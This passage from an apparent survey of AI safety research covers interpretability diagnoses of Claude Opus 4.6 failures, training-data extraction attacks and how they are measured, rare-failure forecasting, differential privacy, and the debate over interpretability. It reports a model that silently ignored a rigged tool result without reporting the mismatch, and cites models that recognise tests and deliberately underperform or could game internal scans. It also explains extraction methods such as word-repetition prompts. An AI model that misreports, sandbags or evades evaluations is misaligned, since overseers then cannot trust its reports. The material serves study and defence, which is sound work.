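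### How a natural language autoencoder works

Few published cases show an interpretability tool helping to diagnose a natural failure, and several of them involve natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build such an autoencoder from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. It takes the description and outputs an activation.

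Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a later layer's activation as input. So the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They then train the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

In the main stage there are no summaries to copy. If $h$ is an activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's description and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, both copies train to reduce the average of $\|h - R(z)\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps to keep the descriptions readable. The researchers measure progress by

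$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false ones. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text. The verbaliser is a language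 model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

In the reward-model game, Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder uncovered the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other tools did so less than 3% of the time. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented documents either, so it can't have worked just by indexing them.

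However, the researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions didn't mention reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to pick. The autoencoder also didn't help agents that could search the pretraining data, because they usually found the invented documents almost immediately.

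### Three failures in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method on failures that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

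The model seemed to assume, on very little evidence, that the user was a foreigner writing in English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some of the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from slight clues. The researchers searched the data and found matching examples. This is the strongest of the three diagnoses because its evidence came from the training data rather than from the interpretability tool. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would have tested the cause directly.

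The second failure occurred when the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

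An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributes to a particular output. In the graph for this answer, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result did. This supports the account of where 491 came from more than it supports the conclusion about deception, which rests on where certain words appeared in the descriptions.

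In the third case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written working repeatedly reached 24. The researchers called this answer thrashing. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and they used the autoencoder to investigate. So, unlike in the language-switching case, the tool didn't supply the hypothesis. To confirm the cause, a developer would need to find the mislabelled problem in the training data and show that removing it stops the behaviour.

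Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no repair for any of the three, though the diagnosis of the language switching suggests correcting or deleting the faulty pairs.

The researchers did intervene in a fourth case, which was not a failure. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line already included "rabbit", the word that ended the second. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, along with related words, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using.

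### Guessing the causes without the tool

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether one could think of these causes without the autoencoder. For each behaviour, they wrote a description that left out the cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, ten times each, for their five best hypotheses. Both models' training data predated the autoencoder paper. Opus 4.8 then judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause. The table gives the number of attempts out of ten in which the matching hypothesis came first or among the first three.

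| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

These scores undermine the argument that interpretability tools are valuable mainly because they suggest hypotheses. In each case, a developer could have found the right hypothesis from a short description and a few guesses. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always reach an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, but four cases are too few to establish that.

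The test was easier than a real diagnosis in some ways. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they could have emphasised the relevant details without meaning to. The rhyme result repeated an earlier finding about Claude Haiku 3.5, which may have been in the guessing models' training data. The language switching is also a partial exception, since in four of ten attempts Opus 4.5 did not identify the cause in its first three guesses.

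More importantly, someone still has to check which of the five guesses is right, and some are harder to check than others. A developer who suspects mismatched language pairs can search the fine-tuning data for them, with or without an autoencoder. It is harder to tell from behaviour alone how a model weighs its own arithmetic against a tool's output, and there the attribution graph did more to confirm the cause than a guess could. Tools might therefore be more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for generating them, although the CHIVE experiment tested a version of that choice and found no benefit from tools that read activations.

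Some hypotheses are obvious but hard to check. For example, safety testers already suspect that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, but they lack a way to measure how often. Anthropic reports that the autoencoder's descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model away from thinking it was being tested, as it should if it tracks the model's suspicion.

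The autoencoder's descriptions are not accurate enough to show how often a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the descriptions indicated this suspicion less often than the model stated it in its responses. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even tokens next to a written statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

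## What tests and guarantees can establish without an explanation

A developer who doesn't know why a failure happens can still measure how often it happens and estimate how much the measurement missed. For leaked training data, a developer can also prove a limit on the damage before anyone attacks the model. But all these methods require someone to decide beforehand which failure to count.

### Developers' own leak tests

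Google now uses the repetition attack to test its own models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, describes 3,750 prompts built from 125 different single-token characters. The models diverged about 59% of the time, and about 0.2% of what they then wrote matched training data, often boilerplate code or web text. When a model didn't diverge, it often refused or misunderstood the request.

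The newer models lost the instruction more often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost it in 44% of attempts. They apparently recited slightly less than that model's 0.35% of tokens, but the evidence for this is weak. If the 0.2% is a share of outputs and not of tokens, it amounts to four or five outputs out of roughly 2,200.

Google also tested for discoverable memorisation. It gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from over 700,000 training documents and checked whether they produced the next 50, exactly or with small differences. The Gemini 2 models reproduced the text much less often than Google's earlier models. An automatic scan found no personal information in the memorised text, which is fairly reassuring because the scanner was designed to flag too much.

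This kind of test can miss a lot of copying because it compares each output only with the document that supplied the opening. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three open base models the first 50 tokens of training documents and searched the models' entire training data for matches. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the outputs contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens, but most of the copied text came from other documents, and only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs reproduced the true continuation.

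An attack that doesn't use training text misses different memorised passages from one that does. Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-Neo 6B, and in their sample the two together revealed 5,628 memorised passages. Prompting with the true opening of each passage revealed 5,010 of these. Prompting with random snippets of Wikipedia revealed only 2,417, even after several hundred billion tokens of output, but 618 of those were passages that the first test had missed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that, in general, a successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed one doesn't show that the model memorised nothing.

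Google has published less about its later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains no figures for memorisation or divergence, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the earlier card for the evaluation approach. Google may still run both tests, but these cards don't show whether leakage has risen or fallen since Gemini 2.5.

### Leaks that nobody asked for

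Barmina and colleagues mainly studied how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They collected 10,000 outputs from each model for each kind of input and counted those with at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data. The ranges cover three models and three sets of training data.

| Input | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
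| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| New sentences resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Openings of training documents | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Coincidence explains very little of this. Barmina and colleagues cite a control from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), in which OLMo 2 32B produced the correct next 50 tokens for 0.74% of passages from its training data and only 0.02% of passages outside it.

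OLMo 3 32B has the highest figure in the table, 41.4%, and copied over four times as often with no prompt as with the openings of training documents. Most of its longest matches were coding exercises and other code, which are less sensitive than a phone number. But an auditor who assumed that the deliberate attack, prompting with document openings, gave an upper limit would have underestimated how often this model copies.

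The figures show how strongly the result of a leak test depends on the input. The researchers tested only base models, using chosen sentences rather than real user traffic, and they warn that alignment training could change the rates in either direction. The figures therefore don't show how often users of a chat assistant receive copied text.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. If each use of the model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

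$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of tests with 10,000 trials would turn up a failure. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03%, and a rate of 0.03% would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A developer would need about three billion clean trials to lower the bound to one failure per billion uses.

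The same equation gives the number of attempts needed to expose a particular memorised text. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, review this calculation, which other researchers had proposed. If a model recites the text with probability $p_x$ on each attempt, the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability $q$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p_x)}$$

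A tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a text that comes up once in 10,000 attempts on average. A tester who stops at 10,000 will miss it 37% of the time.

Failures this rare are common in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions of the kind their developers had trained them to refuse. Each model first answered every question once, always picking the most likely token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% in the second. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

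Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge made fewer such mistakes on Olmo's answers, but its error rate on the other models could differ.

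### Estimating a rare failure from fewer samples

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure rare failures. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the steered copy does, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. From $k$ samples of the steered copy, the estimated failure rate of the original is

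$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose half the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues measured probabilities of about this size with 500 samples, and their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires the model's weights and uses steering, a technique from interpretability research, but it doesn't require an explanation of why the model sometimes answers.

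### Why the bound can lapse

A test that finds no failures limits the failure rate only for inputs like the ones tested. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of their questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The wording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million. When they asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it was 19%. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical. But a tester who ran the first wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers and could have correctly concluded that its failure rate was below 0.03%, a limit that doesn't hold for the second wording.

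Attackers make this problem worse because they look for the worst input. Tests with random snippets of Wikipedia made ChatGPT seem almost free of memorised text, but they did not predict how much it would reproduce when told to repeat a word forever.

The trials also have to be independent. Google's 3,750 repetition prompts used 125 characters, so each character appeared about 30 times. If the outcome depends mainly on the character, the test is closer to 125 trials than to 3,750. If none of the prompts had produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2.4% for 125 trials, compared with 0.08% for 3,750 independent trials.

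Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Barmina and colleagues cite research showing that models can recognise evaluations and deliberately underperform in them. Suppose a model recognises the test in 9,000 of 10,000 trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, so the bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises the test every time, a clean result gives no such bound. The tester usually can't calculate the correction, because nobody has an accurate measure of how often a model recognises a test.

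### Estimating how much memorised text a test missed

Once a test has found some failures, the pattern of repeats contains information about those it hasn't found. If an attack keeps producing the same few passages, it has probably found most of what it can reach. If nearly every passage is new, many more must remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate. Let $N$ be the number of memorised outputs so far, counting repeats, and let $N_1$ be the number of passages that have come up exactly once. Then

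$$P(\text{the next memorised output is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If an attack has produced 110 memorised outputs and 93 passages have appeared only once, the next memorised output has about an 85% chance of being new. To predict further ahead, Nasr and colleagues used a smoothed version of the estimate to simulate the next output, updated the counts and repeated this many times.

They had first considered the method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks 1,000 fish, later catches another 1,000, and finds that 100 of them have marks. Since a tenth of the second catch was marked, the lake should hold about 10,000 fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Models produce some passages far more readily than others, so the same passages keep recurring and the estimate is much too low.

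Good–Turing estimates handle unequal probabilities better, but they were also too low. Nasr and colleagues used the first billion tokens that GPT-Neo 6B produced to estimate that it could release about 3.6 million different 50-token strings. After generating 500 times as much text, they had found over 30 million. The rarest strings made up most of the total, and hardly any of them appeared in the first billion tokens.

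The early estimates also ranked two models in the wrong order. They put the smaller Pythia 1.4B at 4.4 million memorised strings, ahead of GPT-Neo 6B, but with enough queries Pythia produced new ones more slowly and GPT-Neo proved to have memorised more. Nasr and colleagues present these estimates as lower bounds and found them better than several alternatives. A developer can treat a large estimate as a warning, but a small one doesn't show that a model has memorised little. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the text that one kind of attack can extract.

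### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Tests that produce no visible failures can still help forecast rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than a developer can test. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 may never cause a visible failure during testing, but the researchers can still measure that probability.

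They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to forecast floods from shorter records, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers estimate both from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

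For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 should reach $10^{-2}$, and the riskiest in 100,000 $10^{-1}$. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 would then receive at least one query on which it fails about one time in ten.

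Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. This is an important improvement because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

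To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in most of these experiments, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. These forecasts were correct in 75% of cases. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were accurate too, though a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

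The forecasts have three main weaknesses. They depend on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can skew them. Jones and colleagues checked them over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source. They suggest forecasting continuously from real traffic, which would reduce the last problem but could start only after release.

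In a related forecast, Angell and colleagues used their own estimates from 30% of their reworded questions to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the 70% must have had a similar question in the first 30%. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of known questions more than about new subjects.

All these forecasts also require a way to recognise the behaviour in advance. Nobody could have forecast the ChatGPT leak without already checking outputs for copied text.

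### Removing duplicates and blocking copies

A developer can also reduce leaks without knowing how a model stores or releases text. The simplest step is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists it among Google's data-processing steps. In an experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe, deduplication cut memorised output tenfold.

Other evidence suggests that deduplication has a much smaller effect. The Pythia models come in pairs, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated version. When Nasr and colleagues attacked both, the deduplicated models leaked no less memorised text. It made up 0.58% of the output of the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.45% for the ordinary one. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, the figures were 0.60% and 0.55%. One possible reason is that training for the same length of time on fewer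 documents repeats each document more often. Deduplication methods also differ in how much they remove, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Even perfect deduplication would leave the text that appeared only once in the training data. Barmina and colleagues found that copied passages usually had many duplicates there, but 6.6% of the outputs that one model wrote without a prompt contained a copied passage that occurred only once.

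Another option is to check the output. According to *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), products such as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot have used filters that compare each new token, together with the tokens just before it, against the training data. If the new token would complete a copied sequence of a set length, the filter replaces it with the most likely token that wouldn't. This guarantees that the product never outputs an exact copy of that length, whatever causes the model to copy, but it allows copies with small changes.

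The filter also leaks information about the training data. If the product outputs a run of that length, the run can't have been in the training data. An attacker can therefore try to make the product write a chosen sentence and see whether the filter interferes, which reveals whether the developer trained on that sentence.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a stronger protection because it limits what any attack can extract, including attacks that nobody has invented. It requires that a trained model should be almost as likely to turn out the same way whether or not any one record was in the training data. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let $D$ be a dataset, and let $D'$ be the same dataset with one record blanked out. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible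 models,

$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

The same inequality must hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 2$ and a phone number appears in one training record. Let $S$ be all the models from which a certain attack recovers the number. Without the record, the attack might still succeed by luck after one training run in a million. Since $e^2 \approx 7.4$, including the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$. The inequality holds whether the attacker asks the model to repeat "poem", fine-tunes it or reads its weights directly, because it limits how much the weights depend on the record, and the attacker has only the weights to work with.

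The protection is weaker against an attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the training data. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most about 88% certain when $\varepsilon = 2$, since $7.4/(1+7.4) \approx 0.88$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee gives little protection to anything the attacker already had a modest chance of guessing.

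The usual way to meet the definition is to change how training updates the weights. For each training sequence, the procedure computes the update that would best fit that sequence and shrinks it if it is larger than a fixed limit. It then sums these updates, adds random noise and applies the average. The limit prevents any one sequence from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Patterns found in many sequences survive because their contributions add up while the noise stays the same size, so private training works best with very large batches.

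### A private model and its cost

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained an open-weight model of one billion parameters in this way from the start. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences. If the same sequence occurs twice, it counts as two records, and the factor becomes $e^4$, or about 55. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and for seven identical sequences the definition alone allows a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The real risk may be far lower, but deduplication is still useful alongside differential privacy. A long document can also fill several sequences, which the guarantee treats as separate records.

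The allowance $\delta$ also matters more than its size suggests. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so a procedure that published each sequence with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition and still publish between one and two sequences on average. This is a weakness of the formal guarantee more than a likely leak, because adding noise to updates doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

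Sinha and colleagues also tested the model by giving it 50-token openings from about a million training passages. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. If the sample was random, this result alone would give a 95% upper bound of about three memorised passages per million. The training data contains about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so that bound would still allow nearly 400,000 memorised ones. The test is useful mainly as a check that the private training worked as intended, while the mathematical guarantee also covers untested passages.

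Differential privacy came with a large loss of ability. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
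| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap probably comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in longer answers. On science questions, the average factual accuracy score was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

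The loss is largest for facts, as one would expect. A private training procedure can't distinguish a stranger's address from a useful fact that appears on only one page, so it prevents the model from learning much about either. When Merullo and colleagues edited a finished model to remove recitation, they similarly damaged its recall of facts.

Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, so calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security. ChatGPT's leaked text most likely came from pretraining, so private fine-tuning would not have protected it.

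### Failures that the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy covers only harms that depend on a small number of training records. If a person's address appears on hundreds of web pages, the model can learn it just as it learns the capital of France. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't limit a model's ability to give dangerous instructions that appear in many documents.

Private training also offers no protection against the other failures that researchers have traced to training. Training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code produced emergent misalignment, and limiting the influence of each example doesn't usefully limit the combined influence of 6,000 that push in the same direction. The reversal curse comes from the order in which training text states facts, and private training doesn't change that order. Glitch tokens might even become more common, because private training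 reduces what a model can learn from rare text, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

The guarantee would not prevent divergence either. A privately trained transformer could still stop following an instruction to repeat a word, but it would have memorized much less private text that it could then output. Sinha and colleagues report a test that used the openings of training passages as prompts, but they do not report one that used repeated words.

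Differential privacy was possible because researchers could state the harm precisely, as a difference between two training runs, and limit it at every update. A developer could in principle look for similar guarantees against other failures, but nobody has a comparable formula for an assistant that flatters users or turns malicious, since even people who read the same answer can disagree about whether it is a failure.

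The guarantee also covers only the training data. When a user pastes a customer list into a conversation, or an assistant opens a private email during a task, that text is in the prompt, and a privately trained model can repeat it to the wrong person as easily as any other model.

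## The dispute over how far safety can rest on partial understanding

Developers can guarantee little about their models beyond limits on how much training data they leak, and researchers have explained only a few failures well enough to predict new cases. Companies keep releasing more capable models anyway. Researchers disagree about how well people need to understand a model before relying on it, and about whether mechanistic interpretability could provide that understanding in time.

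### The case for understanding models first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants interpretability to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he warned that AI might rival a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for people to have no idea how such systems work.

Amodei's case is partly about jailbreaks. A tester can discover one only by trying it, and there are far too many to try. Someone who could see inside the model might be able to block them all systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Amodei also argues that behavioural tests are unreliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He compares these tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is no basis for trust.

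Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

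A scan is informative only if the model hasn't learned to pass it. Amodei therefore advises developers not to train a model directly on what the scan measures, and to limit how often they change the training in response to a result, because every change leaks a little information about the test. The medical comparison doesn't fully hold here, because a doctor can scan a patient as often as necessary, while a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the scan looks clean gradually makes the scan less trustworthy.

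The main reply is that the field is a long way from such a scan. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features. Since then, tools that read activations have failed to improve forecasts about ordinary conversations, and black-box tools have outperformed them at finding planted flaws. These results make the 2027 goal look optimistic, but they don't refute Amodei's point about deception, because the weakness of internal tools doesn't make behavioural tests any more reliable.

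Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down to address risks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, counts him among the industry leaders who now want a slower pace.

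### Whether mechanism is the right level of explanation

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field has chosen the wrong goal. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A language model is also a complex system, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions, so they expect an account of its individual parts to reveal little about the whole.

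They also argue that a leading model is too large for a paragraph to describe fully. Its weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, under a billionth as much. A summary that short has to leave out unusual cases, which is where safety failures tend to occur. If a paragraph could capture everything a model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something much simpler.

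The track record also supports those who doubt that safety can rest heavily on partial understanding. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind deprioritized work on them in March 2025.

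The argument from size is convincing that a whole model can't be explained in a paragraph, but a developer can repair one failure without explaining the whole model. The cause of glitch tokens in training can be stated in one sentence, and knowing it led researchers to rare strings that nobody had thought to test. Behaviour also doesn't always result from countless weak interactions. In LLaMA-2, two neurons in the second layer are mostly responsible for creating a false attention sink.

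Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a high-level property, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. A model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which is one reason to study patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has removed some dangerous knowledge from them.

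But someone has to decide which property to look for, so the method is no better suited to finding failures nobody has imagined. Persona features describe a model at about this level, and researchers identified them only after seeing emergent misalignment. In the AuditBench comparison, steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate of any tool. The weather analogy also has a weakness. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have equations for air as a fluid, and they check their forecasts against the weather every day. Nobody has equivalent equations or a comparable record of forecasts for language models.

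### One unreliable layer among several

Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability and the leader of Google DeepMind's team in the field, has given up its most ambitious hopes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He still thinks interpretability deserves investment as one layer of defence. He argues that people who call it the only reliable way to detect deception make an "isolated demand for rigor", because they hold black-box methods to a standard that internal methods don't meet either.

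How much a second layer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tests miss}) \times P(\text{internal check misses} \mid \text{tests miss})$$

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerously flawed models and an internal check misses half. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, only 5% of flawed models get past both. But if the flawed models that pass the tests are also hard to interpret internally, the check might miss 90% of them, and 9% of all flawed models would get past both. Nobody knows how often the check would miss models that pass the tests after becoming deceptive through ordinary training, because measuring this would require a collection of such models with known faults. Amodei's advice against training models on the results of an internal scan is meant to keep this miss rate low.

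In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (December 2025) announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress by experiment, using proxy tasks that stand in for a later safety goal and can be scored on today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) was encouraged by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised tests, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes for similar reasons, calling them a boring technique that works.

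This approach guards against a persistent problem in the field, that a method can produce sensible-looking explanations of a network that has learned nothing. Such explanations aren't enough to beat a baseline on a practical task. However, a proxy task can differ from the real problem, as planted flaws seem to differ from natural ones. Practical tasks can also lead researchers away from discoveries that nobody would have thought to reward. Rumbelow and Watkins, for example, weren't looking for failures when they found glitch tokens while sorting embeddings into clusters.

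### Whether a repair needs the cause

Another argument for understanding comes from computer security. A filter blocks known exploits without fixing the vulnerability, as OpenAI's filter against word repetition did, so a lasting repair has to remove the flaw.

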